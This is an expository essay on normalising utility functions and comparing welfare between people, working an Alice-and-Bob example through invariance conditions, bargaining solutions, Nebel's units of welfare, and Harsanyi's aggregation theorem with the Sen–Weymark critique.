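Dividing by the sum is standard in computational social choice, which studies voting and fair division with the tools of computer science. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the reasons researchers give for it. One is that it makes results independent of the scale on which people state their utilities. Another is that we may care more about what fraction of her maximum utility a person gets than about the amount. Both reasons cover multiplying the numbers by a constant but not adding a constant to them. Adding a constant can change the fraction of his maximum that Bob gets from S, which is 40% on his first numbers and 51% on his second.

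Even when utilities must be non-negative, making them sum to 1 can give different results for different versions of the same utility function. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023), a paper on voting rules, assumes that each voter's utilities are non-negative and sum to 1 over the alternatives. Alice's utilities could be 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 or 2/7, 2/7, 3/14, 3/14, which is 40, 40, 30, 30 divided by 140. Both lists represent her preferences, but the gap between P and R is seven times as large in the first. A model of voting may assume that utilities have a meaningful zero, but the voters' preferences over lotteries between the alternatives do not determine that zero.

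Dividing by a maximum or a sum gives the same result for every version of a utility function if the zero is set at a real outcome, such as the status quo. If m(u) is the utility of the status quo, a change of scale turns it into a·m(u) + b, like the utility of any other outcome. The constant b therefore cancels when we measure distances from the status quo, and every distance is multiplied by a. The largest distance and the root of the summed squares of the distances are also multiplied by a, so dividing by either removes it. The status quo must be the same outcome in every version, but it need not be neutral, good or bad for the person.

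If S is the status quo, measuring from S turns Bob's first numbers into −2, −4, 6 and 0, and his second into −6, −12, 18 and 0. Dividing by the largest gain gives −0.33, −0.67, 1 and 0 in both cases. Dividing by the sum would still fail here, because Bob's gains and losses happen to add up to zero. Dividing by the sum of their sizes, 12 or 36, avoids this. Dividing by the largest gain fails for anyone who already likes the status quo best, as Alice would if it were Q, because their largest gain is zero.

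When people divide up goods, receiving nothing can serve as the zero, and it is then harmless to make a person's utilities for the goods sum to 1. A list of political candidates has no such outcome. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* quotes the economist Amartya Sen on a variant that doesn't need one, which sets the worst alternative to 0 and then makes the utilities sum to 1. This variant gives the same result for every version of a utility function, because the worst alternative's utility changes with the scale. Bob's normalised utility for P, for example, is 0.125 on both of his lists.

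Sometimes the form of the utility function makes the normalisation independent of where zero is set. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses utility functions that are weighted sums of an outcome's features, with non-negative weights. It divides the weights by either their sum or the square root of the sum of their squares. Each weight is the difference in utility made by one more unit of a feature, so adding a constant to the utility function doesn't change it. The sum of the weights is the difference in utility between two named outcomes, one with one unit of every feature and one with none.

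### What a scheme that passes does

N multiplies u by a positive number and adds a constant, so N(u) is itself a version of u. If N also gives the same result for every version, it assigns a single version to each utility class. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* defines an "individual normalisation" as a map from utility classes to utility functions. Applying N a second time changes nothing, because N(u) already has its zero at 0 and its unit at 1.

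Normalising therefore tells us nothing new about a person and alters none of their choices.

A normalised utility can be meaningful even though the original scale is arbitrary. "Bob's range-normalised utility for P is 0.2" is true whichever list of his utilities we start from, so it meets Suppes and Zinnes's definition of a meaningful statement. It means that P lies a fifth of the way from his worst option to his best. Under the failing schemes, normalised utilities are meaningless. For example, "Bob's utility for P, divided by his maximum, is 0.2" can be true of one list and false of another that describes him equally well. The two conditions have no bearing on whether a fifth of Bob's range matters as much as a fifth of Alice's.

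The requirement that a normalisation give the same result for every version of a utility function is very easy to satisfy. For example, a rule could give everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1, except that people who prefer P to R get 1,000 for their best. This rule meets the requirement because whether someone prefers P to R does not depend on the version, but it would let Alice outvote several hundred people with Bob's preferences.

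Any two passing schemes differ only by quantities that are the same for every version of a utility function. If s₁ and s₂ both meet the condition on the unit, a change of scale multiplies both by a, so their ratio stays the same. If m₁ and m₂ both meet the condition on the zero, (m₂ − m₁)/s₁ also stays the same. Conversely, multiplying an acceptable unit by any positive invariant factor gives another acceptable unit. For example, Alice's standard deviation is 0.5 times her range in all her versions, and Bob's is 0.37 times his. Switching from one unit to the other rescales Alice's utilities relative to Bob's, and choosing between the units requires an argument other than invariance.

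So far, each person's scale has depended only on that person's utilities. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* distinguishes such schemes from collective normalisations, in which the scale for one function may also depend on the other functions. A collective normalisation has to pass the same test separately for each function it uses.

### Normalising for one person

A single decision-maker never needs to normalise, but choosing the version well can make the numbers easier to read. If the worst option has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, each option's utility equals its matching probability from the uniqueness proof. For Bob's S, this is 40%.

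Health researchers measure utilities by asking for this probability. The HTA Glossary's entry *standard gamble (SG)* describes a method in which a person compares a certain option with an uncertain one, and the researcher looks for the probability at which they prefer neither. Suppose the certain option is life with some illness, and the gamble offers either full health or death. If the person is indifferent when the chance of full health is 80%, the illness has a utility of 0.8 for them, on a scale with death at 0 and full health at 1.

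Utilities between 0 and 1 can also be read as probabilities. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, interpret the expected utility of a lottery as the probability that it outperforms a second, independent lottery. For Bob, if the second lottery gives P with probability 0.2, S with 0.2 and R with 0.6, and ties count as success, then Q never succeeds, P succeeds with probability 0.2, S with 0.4 and R always. These probabilities are his four normalised utilities. An even chance of P or R succeeds with probability 0.6, which is also its expected utility.

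Normalising can also show whether two lists describe the same preferences. Range normalisation turns both 2, 0, 10, 4 and 13, 7, 37, 19 into 0.2, 0, 1, 0.4, so they describe the same preferences, although this is not obvious from the original numbers. Any other passing scheme would also give matching results for these lists, and would give different results for two lists that represent different preferences.

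### Indifference and disagreement about the reference outcomes

We proved the two conditions assuming that the person prefers some outcome to another. If the person is indifferent between all the outcomes, every utility is the same number c, and no acceptable unit exists. Multiplying c by a and then adding (1 − a)c gives c again, so the function and its unit stay the same. But the condition on the unit requires it to be multiplied by a. Only 0 stays the same when multiplied by a, and we cannot divide by 0.

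When a person gives every option the same utility, *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* leaves the function as it is, on the grounds that its scale makes no difference. That is correct for comparing totals, because the person adds the same amount to every option's total. Setting all their utilities to 0 has the same effect on the comparison and also gives the same result for every version of the function.

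Near-indifference needs no such exception. Multiplying Alice's numbers by a millionth makes them almost equal but leaves them in the same utility class, and range normalisation returns them to 1, 1, 0, 0. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* represents the classes as the points of a sphere, with complete indifference as an extra point that cannot be separated from the others. For four options, this is an ordinary sphere, where two coordinates fix a position, just as two numbers were enough to describe Bob. Only preferences involving further outcomes could show that someone cares very little which of the four options comes about.

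Schemes that use two named outcomes have problems more often. They are undefined for anyone indifferent between the two, as Alice is between R and S. If people rank the two in opposite orders, the unit is negative for some of them. With P at 0 and R at 1, Bob's utilities keep the right order, but Alice's become 0, 0, 1, 1, which reverses her preferences. Using the absolute value of the gap gives her 0, 0, −1, −1 instead and still passes the test. Alice and Bob need some such repair, because they share no strict preference between any two of the four options.

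Another remedy is to choose reference outcomes on which everyone agrees. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), the economists Fleurbaey and Zuber justify a scale for people with preferences over their own consumption, on which everyone has the same marginal utility at a poverty line. Marginal utility is the rate at which utility rises with consumption. A change of scale only multiplies it by *a*, so it is an acceptable unit as long as everyone at the poverty line would gain from consuming more.

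### Ranks and the limit of two statistics

Replacing utilities by ranks gives Q, P, S and R the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 for Bob. Ranks stay the same under every increasing transformation, including all positive affine ones and the squaring that changed his attitude to risk. But ranking is not a normalisation, because it discards the strength of preference that the lotteries revealed, and so the ranks are not a version of Bob's utility function. A person with utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 would need a two-thirds chance of R, with Q otherwise, to give up S, whereas 40% is enough for Bob.

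D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci (2017), in *How to standardize (if you must)*, exclude ranks on similar grounds. They want to compare figures from different settings, such as citations of papers in mathematics and in physics. In one example, a list of a hundred values has ten 6s, one 5 and eighty-nine 2s, and a second list has nine 6s, one 3 and ninety 2s. The 3 ranks tenth in its list and the 5 ranks eleventh in its own, but the 5 stands out far more, because it is 2.09 standard deviations above its list's mean and the 3 is only 0.55 above.

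They therefore require a standardising function to preserve the order of distances within a list, so that larger gaps stay larger and equal gaps stay equal. The function must then send the midpoint of two values to the midpoint of their standardised values, and an increasing function that does this for every pair is a straight line. They also require that the function use only chosen summary statistics of each list, that these statistics take the same values in every standardised list, and that a list which already has those values stay unchanged.

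An affine change of scale has only a slope and an intercept to choose, so it can bring at most two statistics to prescribed values. If Alice's and Bob's utilities both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, her lowest is −1 and his is −1.07, and no further adjustment can make these equal too. D'Agostino and colleagues prove a precise version of this for location statistics, such as the mean or the maximum, which rise by b when every value does, and dispersion statistics, such as the range, which stay the same when b is added to every value. Multiplying the values by a must multiply each statistic by some fixed power of a. If a normalisation uses at least two such statistics, none of which can be worked out from the rest, it uses exactly two. Apart from the choice of target values, its form is (u − location)/dispersion, with the square root of the variance as the denominator if the dispersion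 statistic is the variance.

All functions of this form meet the conditions on m and s. This follows from the theorem's assumptions, because a location statistic that scales with a is exactly an acceptable zero, and the dispersion statistic, after taking the right root, is an acceptable unit. The new result is the limit of two.

The framework is less strict about normalisations that use a single statistic, and allows dividing by the mean or the maximum. This makes sense for citation counts, because zero means no citations in every field. D'Agostino and colleagues compare two fields of equal size in which each paper in the first has q more citations than its counterpart in the second. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives counterparts identical scores. Dividing by the mean gives a below-average paper in the first field a higher score than its counterpart in the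 second. Someone comparing the fields might want the score to reflect the q extra citations, since people did cite those papers more often, but adding q to all of Bob's utilities doesn't reflect any difference in Bob.

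## Which rules for combining utilities survive separate changes of scale

To choose one option for both Alice and Bob, we need a rule that ranks the options from their two utility functions. An obvious rule is to add the numbers. With the original numbers, the totals are 12 for P, 10 for Q, 10 for R and 4 for S, so P wins. If we double Bob's numbers to 4, 0, 20 and 8, his preferences between lotteries are unchanged, but R now beats P by 20 to 14.

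### What the sum depends on

If we multiply Bob's numbers by k and leave Alice's alone, P's total is 10 + 2k and R's is 10k. P has the higher total when k is below 1.25, and R does when k is above that. Bob's preferences give no reason to use one value of k rather than another.

A rule survives separate rescaling if it gives the same result whichever version of each person's utility function we use. The sum fails this test, but it ranks some pairs of options the same way at every scale. Bob prefers P to Q and Alice is indifferent between them, so P has the larger total for every positive k. R ranks above S for the same reason. The ranking depends on k only when people disagree, as Alice and Bob do about P and R.

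*Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) describes several responses to this problem. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins wanted economists to recommend a policy only if it made someone better off and nobody worse off, and to leave all other choices to politics. Pivato thinks that rough comparisons between people are often possible. Few would deny that someone whose family is healthy and safe is better off than someone whose family is suffering in a concentration camp. Many policy choices, such as whether to spend public money on disaster relief, need no finer comparison. In Alice and Bob's case, we would only need to know whether k should be above or below 1.25.

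The same problem arises for a single agent. Stuart Armstrong, whose forum posts introduced the term "utility class" used here, considers an agent that is unsure which of two utility functions is its own. It gives u a probability of p and v a probability of 1 − p. There is nobody to bargain with or to threaten, so it seems that the agent should simply follow

w = pu + (1 − p)v.

Adding a constant c to u adds pc to w, which gives another version of w. But multiplying u by r gives rpu + (1 − p)v, which is usually not a version of w. We therefore cannot extend the formula from utility functions to utility classes by writing [w] = p[u] + (1 − p)[v], because different choices of functions from [u] and [v] can lead to different preferences.

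Suppose the agent thinks that Alice's function and Bob's are equally likely to be its own. With the original numbers, P averages 6 and R averages 5. If we double Bob's numbers, P averages 7 and R averages 10. This changes the ranking exactly as raising the probability of Bob's function from 1/2 to 2/3 would. Giving each function a probability of 1/2 therefore doesn't determine how much influence it has unless we also fix the ratio of their units.

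### When the zeros matter

Because Bob exists whichever option we choose, adding a constant to his utilities changes every option's total equally and cannot change the winner. If one option contains an additional person, the two totals contain different numbers of utilities, so moving the zero point of everyone's scale changes them by different amounts. Suppose we can have either two people with utilities of 5 each or three people with utilities of 4 each. The larger group has the larger total, 12 against 10. Subtracting 3 from everyone's utility reverses the order, giving the larger group a total of 3 and the smaller group 4. The averages keep their order, falling from 4 to 1 for the larger group and from 5 to 2 for the smaller. This agrees with the earlier result about weighted sums, since the weights in an average add up to 1 however many people there are.

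Comparing totals across populations of different sizes therefore requires fixing the zero. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson do so by requiring that 0 represent a life neutral in some sense. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, doubts that this is just a convention and asks how it differs from assuming that well-being has a more informative scale.

### Which comparisons each rule needs

In the 1970s Amartya Sen developed a general way to find out what a rule assumes about comparisons between people. We first decide which comparisons are meaningful, then work out which changes to everyone's utility numbers would preserve them. A rule that uses only meaningful comparisons must rank the options the same way after any of these changes. Morreau and Weymark (2016) call this requirement information invariance in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, and cite Bossert and Weymark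 (2004), *Utility in Social Choice*, for the main sets of permitted changes.

Four of these sets matter here, and the table applies them to the sum and to the rule "help the worst off", which ranks each option by the lowest utility anyone has under it. The population is fixed.

| Assumption | Permitted changes | Sum | Help the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate zeros and units | each person's u becomes au + b, with their own a and b | not meaningful | not meaningful |
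| Shared unit only | same a for everyone, but each person has their own b | meaningful | not meaningful |
| Shared zero and unit | same a and same b for everyone | meaningful | meaningful |
| Comparable levels only | any increasing function, the same one for everyone | not meaningful | meaningful |

The sum requires comparable gains and losses, because it weighs Alice's loss from moving from P to R against Bob's gain. Helping the worst off requires comparable levels. On the first numbers, this rule selects P, where the lower of the two utilities is 2, while every other option gives somebody 0. If we add 20 to Alice's numbers, Bob has the lower utility under every option, and the rule selects R, his favourite. With a shared unit but separate zeros, we may add 20 to Alice's numbers alone, so the rule is not meaningful. With a shared zero, we would have to add 20 to Bob's as well, and the rule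 would still select P.

Adding up well-being requires more than levels that can be compared across people. The philosopher Shelly Kagan wrote in 1998 that a sum presupposes numbers we can compare in this way, and Nebel (2023) replies in *The Sum of Well-Being* that it presupposes much more. Suppose one option gives two people 5 each and another gives them 1 and 8. The first option has the larger total, 10 against 9, but if we square all four numbers, the totals become 50 and 65 and the second option has the larger one. Squaring preserves the order of all the levels, so the rule of helping the worst off favours the first option either way.

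If Alice's and Bob's levels were comparable on the first numbers, P would beat R on both rules, because P gives the two people 10 and 2 while R gives them 10 and 0. Applying the same increasing function to all these numbers cannot put R ahead. Doubling Bob's numbers changed the winner only because we did not double Alice's too.

Squaring is not a permitted change of scale for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so a few comparisons of levels can make gains comparable too. Suppose Alice is as well off with P as Bob is with R, and as well off with R as he is with Q. On the first numbers, these equalities are 10 = 10 and 0 = 0. A change of scale that preserves both must use the same a and the same b for both people, so their utilities share a zero and a unit. Preferences over lotteries do not establish such equalities, so preferences alone leave each person with a separate zero and unit.

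Sen's method shows which comparisons between people a rule needs, but those comparisons still have to be justified. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, regard richer information about well-being as the most promising way around Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no satisfactory rule can rely on people's rankings alone. Pivato points out that someone who rejects the assumed comparisons can reject whatever follows from them. Even someone who accepts them in principle may be unable to apply them to real people.

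The fact that a rule survives a set of changes doesn't show that the comparisons those changes destroy are impossible. In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel cites the philosopher Isaac Levi's warning against this mistake. A utilitarian, for example, might think that Alice is clearly worse off than Bob and still hold that only gains and losses matter.

### Bargaining without a shared unit

Some rules for choosing between P and R do not require comparing one person's utility with another's. Suppose Alice and Bob can agree on any option or any lottery over the options, and that failure to agree leads to a breakdown outcome with utility 0 for both. John Nash's solution, published in 1950, is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over breakdown.

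Only lotteries between P and R need considering, because moving probability from Q to P, or from S to R, helps Bob and costs Alice nothing. If P has probability p and R has the rest, Alice gains 10p and Bob gains 2p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 8p. The product is

10p(10 − 8p) = 100p − 80p²,

which is largest when p = 100/160, or 62.5%. Alice's expected utility is then 6.25 and Bob's is 5.

To check that Alice's scale doesn't matter, we can replace her u by 5u + 30. P and Q are now worth 80 to her, and R, S and breakdown are worth 30. Her gain from the lottery is 50p, so the product is five times as large for every p and still peaks at p = 62.5%. In general, the added constants cancel when we subtract the breakdown utilities, and separate changes of scale multiply every product by the same positive number. As in the ice-cream puzzle, the constant must be added to every utility, including the one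 for breakdown. If we left Alice's breakdown utility at 0, the calculation would give P a probability of only 32.5%.

Although the Nash solution uses no shared unit, it implies an exchange rate between Alice's gains and Bob's. Dividing Alice's numbers by 6.25 and Bob's by 5 gives each of them 1 from the agreed lottery. The totals for P and R are then both 2 (1.6 + 0.4 and 0 + 2). Compared with the first numbers, this scale gives Bob's utilities 1.25 times as much weight relative to Alice's, which is the value of k at which P and R tied. The exchange rate comes from the agreements available to them, not from any evidence about whose gain matters more.

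The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain they could have obtained. For both Alice and Bob, that gain is 10. Alice gets a fraction p of hers and Bob gets (10 − 8p)/10 of his. The two fractions are equal when p = 5/9, or about 56%. A fraction of a gain stays the same under any change of scale, so this rule needs no shared unit either.

Giving both people equal gains would also select 5/9 here, but only because their largest gains happen to be the same number. Doubling Bob's numbers leaves the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution at 5/9, but equal gains then require 10p = 20 − 16p, which raises the probability of P to 10/13, or about 77%.

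These rules avoid comparisons between people by using outcomes other than the ones they are choosing between. The Nash solution uses the breakdown outcome, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also uses each person's best possible agreement. Pivato lists relative utilitarianism, the sum of range-normalised utilities, alongside these two solutions, and it uses each person's best and worst outcomes. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, cites a result about rules that have no such reference points and rank any two distributions of utility by the numbers in those distributions alone. If such a rule survives separate rescaling and always prefers a distribution that is better for someone and worse for nobody, it must be a serial dictatorship, in which one person's preference decides, a second person's counts only if the first is indifferent, and so on.

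A bargaining rule that depends on the breakdown outcome can be unattractive as an account of fairness. Suppose breakdown gave Bob a utility of 4, the same as S, and still gave Alice 0. The Nash product becomes 10p(6 − 8p), and the probability of P falls from 62.5% to 37.5%. Bob does better because he has less to lose if the talks fail. This may be a sensible prediction of how he and Alice would settle, but an impartial adviser might not want to reward him for having less to lose.

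Under these rules, the outcome also cannot depend on how much is at stake for each person. If Alice's life depended on getting P or Q while Bob only risked a dull afternoon, their preferences over lotteries could still be those in the table, and both solutions would select the same lotteries as before. Pivato concludes that rejecting comparisons between people doesn't necessarily lead to desirable bargains. He notes that some rival solutions require such comparisons but satisfy conditions that may be quite attractive.

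### Whether arbitrary units force invariance

Information invariance assumes that if a unit is arbitrary, any change in the numbers that a new unit could produce must leave the ranking of options the same. Sen noticed a difficulty with this in 1977. Everyone's numbers might double because someone has halved the unit of measurement, or because everyone has become twice as well off. The ranking should stay the same in the first case but might reasonably change in the second, yet a rule that uses only the numbers must treat both cases alike.

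Morreau and Weymark construct an example with two people whose welfare we can measure on a common scale. The rule chooses the option with the larger total if everyone reaches a minimum acceptable level of 25 under both options. Otherwise, it chooses the option that is better for the worst off. Option x gives the two people 40 and 70, and option y gives them 50 each. Everyone is above the minimum under both options, so the rule chooses x, which has a total of 110 compared with 100 for y.

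Now suppose that everyone's welfare really halves, so that option x gives 20 and 35 and y gives 25 each. Since x leaves someone below the minimum of 25, y wins. If we then describe the same reduced welfare in units half as large, the numbers are again 40 and 70 for x and 50 each for y. But the minimum also doubles, to 50, so y still wins, as it should when only the units change.

The first and last descriptions contain the same utility numbers but require different rankings, so Morreau and Weymark make the scale an input to the rule along with the numbers. They note that a utility of 1 can stand for the best possible level of well-being on a scale from 0 to 1, and for the worst on a scale from 1 to 3. On their account, the ranking has to stay the same only if the numbers and the scale change together. A theorist may then choose any ranking that meets the other conditions for any one set of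 scales, and invariance determines the ranking on every other set.

Nebel agrees that requiring invariance confuses real changes with changes of unit, but in *Utils and Shmutils* he objects that Morreau and Weymark need a different function for each scale. In his view, they give up on finding a single function that ranks distributions correctly on all equivalent scales. He instead attaches units to the quantities themselves, as physicists do when they give a mass as 5 kilograms rather than 5. Someone's welfare would then be 5 utils, and a constant in a rule for combining welfare may need units too.

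One of his examples is the view that adding a person makes things better only if their welfare is above some critical level. Suppose this level is 5 utils. Adding someone with 1 util makes things worse, and adding someone with 10 utils makes things better. If 1 util equals 10 shmutils, the person with 1 util has 10 shmutils and the critical level is 50, so adding them still makes things worse. The verdict depends on the person's welfare, not on the unit used to measure it.

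The growth of trees shows why this does not require a natural unit. If a tree starts at 1 metre and doubles in height every year, its height in metres after time t is 2 raised to the power t/(1 year). Suppose Ann grows one tree for one year and another for two, while Ben grows two trees for a year and nine months each. Ben's trees are taller on average, about 3.4 metres against 3. If all the trees grow for twelve times as long, Ann's are taller on average. Counting the original durations in months does not reverse the comparison, because the "1 year" in the formula becomes "12 months", so the reversal does not show that the year is a natural unit of time.

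Whether Nebel is right matters because the requirement he rejects, that multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number never changes which distribution is better, rules out many moral views. Nebel proves that no standard view giving priority to the worse off can meet it if welfare may be negative. Suppose everyone starts at 0, and giving one person 1 unit while taking w units from another makes things neither better nor worse. By the requirement, giving one person 2 units while taking 2w from another is also neutral. Making the original exchange twice, with different people each time, is neutral too. But the two smaller exchanges spread the same total gains and losses more evenly, so a view that gives priority to the worse off must rank them above the single larger exchange and cannot treat both options as neutral.

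The objection applies to separate rescaling as well. John Harsanyi's theorem derives a weighted sum of people's utilities from conditions on choice under risk. In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022), Nebel argues that neither the theorem nor its conclusion requires comparisons between people, provided the weights carry units. Suppose the weights on Alice's and Bob's original numbers are both 1. If Bob's numbers double, his weight must fall to 1/2, just as a price per kilogram is half the price per two kilograms. P's total is then 10 + 4/2 = 12 and R's is 20/2 = 10, as before. The arbitrariness of units is therefore a reason against adding the raw numbers, but not against weighted sums in general.

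One reply is that these constants need a justification of their own, and Nebel accepts that positing them without one may be a disadvantage for a theory. He compares them to the gravitational constant, which physicists accept because the law relating force, mass and distance requires it. The comparison is limited because physicists can measure the gravitational constant by experiment. Nebel also says that we cannot be as confident in any rule for combining welfare as in a physical law.

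John Broome suggests instead that ethical judgements help to determine the weights, and so the common measure. On his view, saying that one person's benefit counts for more than another's means that it would be better to bring about the first benefit. If Broome is right, we can't use the common measure to discover which benefit counts for more, because we must already have answered that question to construct it. In a forum comment, Nebel says that he doesn't think Broome is right and tends to prefer the view that there is some independent way of comparing people.

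In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel criticises his earlier proposal in *Utils and Shmutils* for taking for granted that well-being can be added, multiplied and divided like a physical quantity. He also thinks that Morreau and Weymark leave it unclear what gives a welfare number its meaning. His newer framework replaces the numbers with the levels of well-being they are supposed to represent, so changing the unit does not change the rule's input. He still grants that, other things being equal, a theory that satisfies the principle behind the invariance conditions is preferable to one that violates it.

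Both proposals concern well-being, where a real doubling may make sense. If a utility function records only preferences over lotteries, doubling it cannot represent a real change. A weight with units can keep the result the same when we double Bob's numbers, but his preferences do not determine the weight. With the first numbers, weights of 1 for Alice and 1 for Bob select P by 12 to 10, while weights of 1 and 2 select R by 20 to 14. Both rules survive every separate change of scale if the weights change along with the units.

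## Whether the expected-utility scale is the one to add up

Weights that carry units keep a sum of utilities from depending on the choice of scale, but they don't explain why society should add utilities rather than multiply them or look only at the worst off. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem offers a reason to add them that does not assume any comparison between people. Economists and philosophers still disagree about what quantity is being added.

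### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem concerns a social observer, meaning any person or institution that ranks options on behalf of a group. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it with three conditions:

- Each individual's preferences over lotteries meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The observer's preferences over the same lotteries meet them too.
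- The Pareto principle holds: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer, and if someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.

Take any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions u₁, …, uₙ for the individuals and W for the observer. If the conditions hold, there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery,

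W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, Weymark (1991) calls such rules "weighted utilitarian". The constant b affects only where the observer's zero lies.

One more condition makes the weights unique once we have chosen a version of every function. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, call it Independent Prospects: for each person, there are two lotteries that everyone else finds equally good but that person does not. Alice and Bob meet this condition. Bob prefers P to Q, and Alice is indifferent between them. Bob finds S as good as a 40% chance of R and a 60% chance of Q, while Alice prefers the gamble because it might give her Q. If the two had identical preferences, weights of 1 and 1 would produce the same ranking as weights of 3 and −1.

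To see why the conditions force a sum, suppose the observer has assigned 12 to P and 10 to both Q and R. The number for S is then no longer open. Consider two lotteries:

- a three-quarters chance of P and a one-quarter chance of S;
- a three-quarters chance of Q and a one-quarter chance of R.

Alice's expected utility is 7.5 under both lotteries, and Bob's is 2.5. Both are therefore indifferent between the lotteries, and by the Pareto principle the observer must be too. The second lottery has an expected value of 10 for the observer, so the first must too, which means S must have the number 4. The observer's four numbers are then the sums of Alice's and Bob's utilities. If the observer instead used the products, 20, 0, 0 and 0, the first lottery would be worth 15 and the second 0, even though Alice and Bob are both indifferent between them.

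The general argument works the same way. Because of the Pareto principle, the observer's expected utility for a lottery can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities for it. Mixing two lotteries averages the individuals' expected utilities and the observer's in the same proportions. The function from the individuals' expected utilities to the observer's therefore preserves averages, and every such function is a weighted sum plus a constant. Bob's weight must be positive because P is better than Q for him and no worse for Alice, and a similar comparison determines the sign of Alice's weight.

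The case for adding up expected utilities depends heavily on the condition that the observer maximises expected utility too. Nash's bargaining solution respects the Pareto principle but violates this condition, because it selects a lottery between P and R over either option for certain, and nobody who maximises expected utility prefers a lottery to both of its possible outcomes. Peter Diamond objected to the condition in 1967 on grounds of fairness. If giving an indivisible prize to Alice is as good as giving it to Bob, the condition implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to one of them outright.

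The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose Alice gives rain a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.5. A sum of their expected utilities with weights of 1 multiplies her utility if it rains by 0.8 and his by 0.5, and her utility if it stays dry by 0.2 and his by 0.5. The exchange rate between their utilities would then depend on the weather, which is impossible for an observer with a single utility function for outcomes. Mongin and Pivato show that if two people have different utility functions and agree about at least one pair of prospects, the conditions can hold together only if their probabilities are identical.

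### Weights without named versions

Suppose the observer ranks by the sum of Alice's original numbers and Bob's, with weights of 1 and 1. If we rewrite Alice's utilities as 100, 100, 0, 0, her weight must fall to 0.1 to keep the same ranking, but the observer is no less concerned about her.

A second observer prefers R to P, with weights of 1 for Alice and 2 for Bob on the original numbers. Doubling Bob's numbers makes these weights 1 and 1 as well. Both observers can truthfully say that they give Alice and Bob equal weight, yet they disagree about which option is best, so "equal weights" has no meaning unless we specify which versions of the utility functions the weights apply to.

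Harsanyi recognised in 1955 that the weights vary with the chosen utility functions and that different observers could have different weights. He later proposed choosing versions of the functions that make the weights equal. Mongin and Pivato point out that this is trivial and that no assumption of the theorem justifies it. An argument for equal weights, such as Karni and Weymark's, has to add a premise about which versions of the functions to use. Another version of the theorem, called "anonymous" in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas's *Utilitarianism with and without Expected Utility*, adds a condition of impartiality between people, which leads to an unweighted sum. It relies on one common ranking for all individuals, so its premises already include comparisons between them.

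### The Sen–Weymark critique

Even with the weights settled, the theorem supports utilitarianism only if the numbers it adds measure how well off people are. Sen doubted that they do, in papers from 1969 onwards, and Weymark set out the objection formally in 1991. Both question the restriction to positive affine transformations, which the discussion of weights assumes.

That restriction follows from a decision to represent preferences by expected value. We could instead calculate Bob's expected utility for each lottery and then take its square root. A larger number has a larger root, so the roots rank all lotteries exactly as he does. We have to take the root after averaging, because transforming the outcomes' utilities first would change his attitude to risk, as squaring them did. S and the gamble with a 40% chance of R both have an expected utility of 4, so both get 2 on the new scale.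 If we averaged the roots for R and Q instead, the gamble would get only 1.26.

Bob's welfare, meaning how well his life goes for him, could follow the roots without contradicting his preferences. The table assumes that it does follow them and that Alice's welfare equals her utility.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's welfare and utility | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob's utility | 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
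| Bob's welfare | 1.41 | 0 | 3.16 | 2 |
| Sum of utilities | 12 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Sum of welfare | 11.41 | 10 | 3.16 | 2 |

An observer who adds utilities is indifferent between Q and R, while one who adds welfare ranks Q far above R. The first observer ranks options by Alice's welfare plus the square of Bob's, rather than by the sum of their welfare. Going from P to R would give Bob about three times as much extra welfare as going from P to S, not four times.

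Conversely, if each person's welfare were the square of their utility, with utilities measured from 0 upwards, adding utilities would mean adding the square roots of welfare. This gives priority to the worse off, because the same gain in welfare adds more to the total when it goes to someone who has less. The same ranking of lotteries can therefore be utilitarian on one welfare scale and prioritarian on another. In a passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote, Weymark concludes that the linearity of Harsanyi's formula has no significance, since it depends solely on an arbitrary choice of representation.

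A person's attitude to risk is one reason why utility and welfare might differ. Thoma (2026) notes in *The precision fallacy* that the expected-utility conditions do not require people to be neutral about risk in pursuing what they want. Someone might value every additional euro equally and still prefer a certain €450 to an even chance of €1,000 or nothing. Their utility function for money must then be curved, even though they value money linearly. Mongin and Pivato make the point by comparing utility differences. If a person prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, the step from $0 to $500 adds more utility than the step from $500 to $1,000. This only restates the choice, and does not show that the first $500 would satisfy the person more than the second.

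Part of Harsanyi's conclusion still holds after the critique. Whatever increasing transformations we apply, the observer's ranking still comes from a sum of terms, one for each person. So how the observer trades off Alice's gains against Bob's does not depend on how anyone else fares. Mongin and Pivato would count this as a major insight into social welfare if the terms had a welfare interpretation.

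They also separate two claims that critics of Harsanyi sometimes confuse. The first is that the expected-utility conditions do not entail that utility measures welfare. The second is that utility does not in fact measure welfare. The first does not imply the second, so defenders of Harsanyi can add a premise that connects utility to welfare, provided they argue for it. Suzuki, for example, adds the Bernoulli hypothesis, on which a lottery is as good for a person as the expected value of their good, but this assumes the connection that Sen wanted someone to justify.

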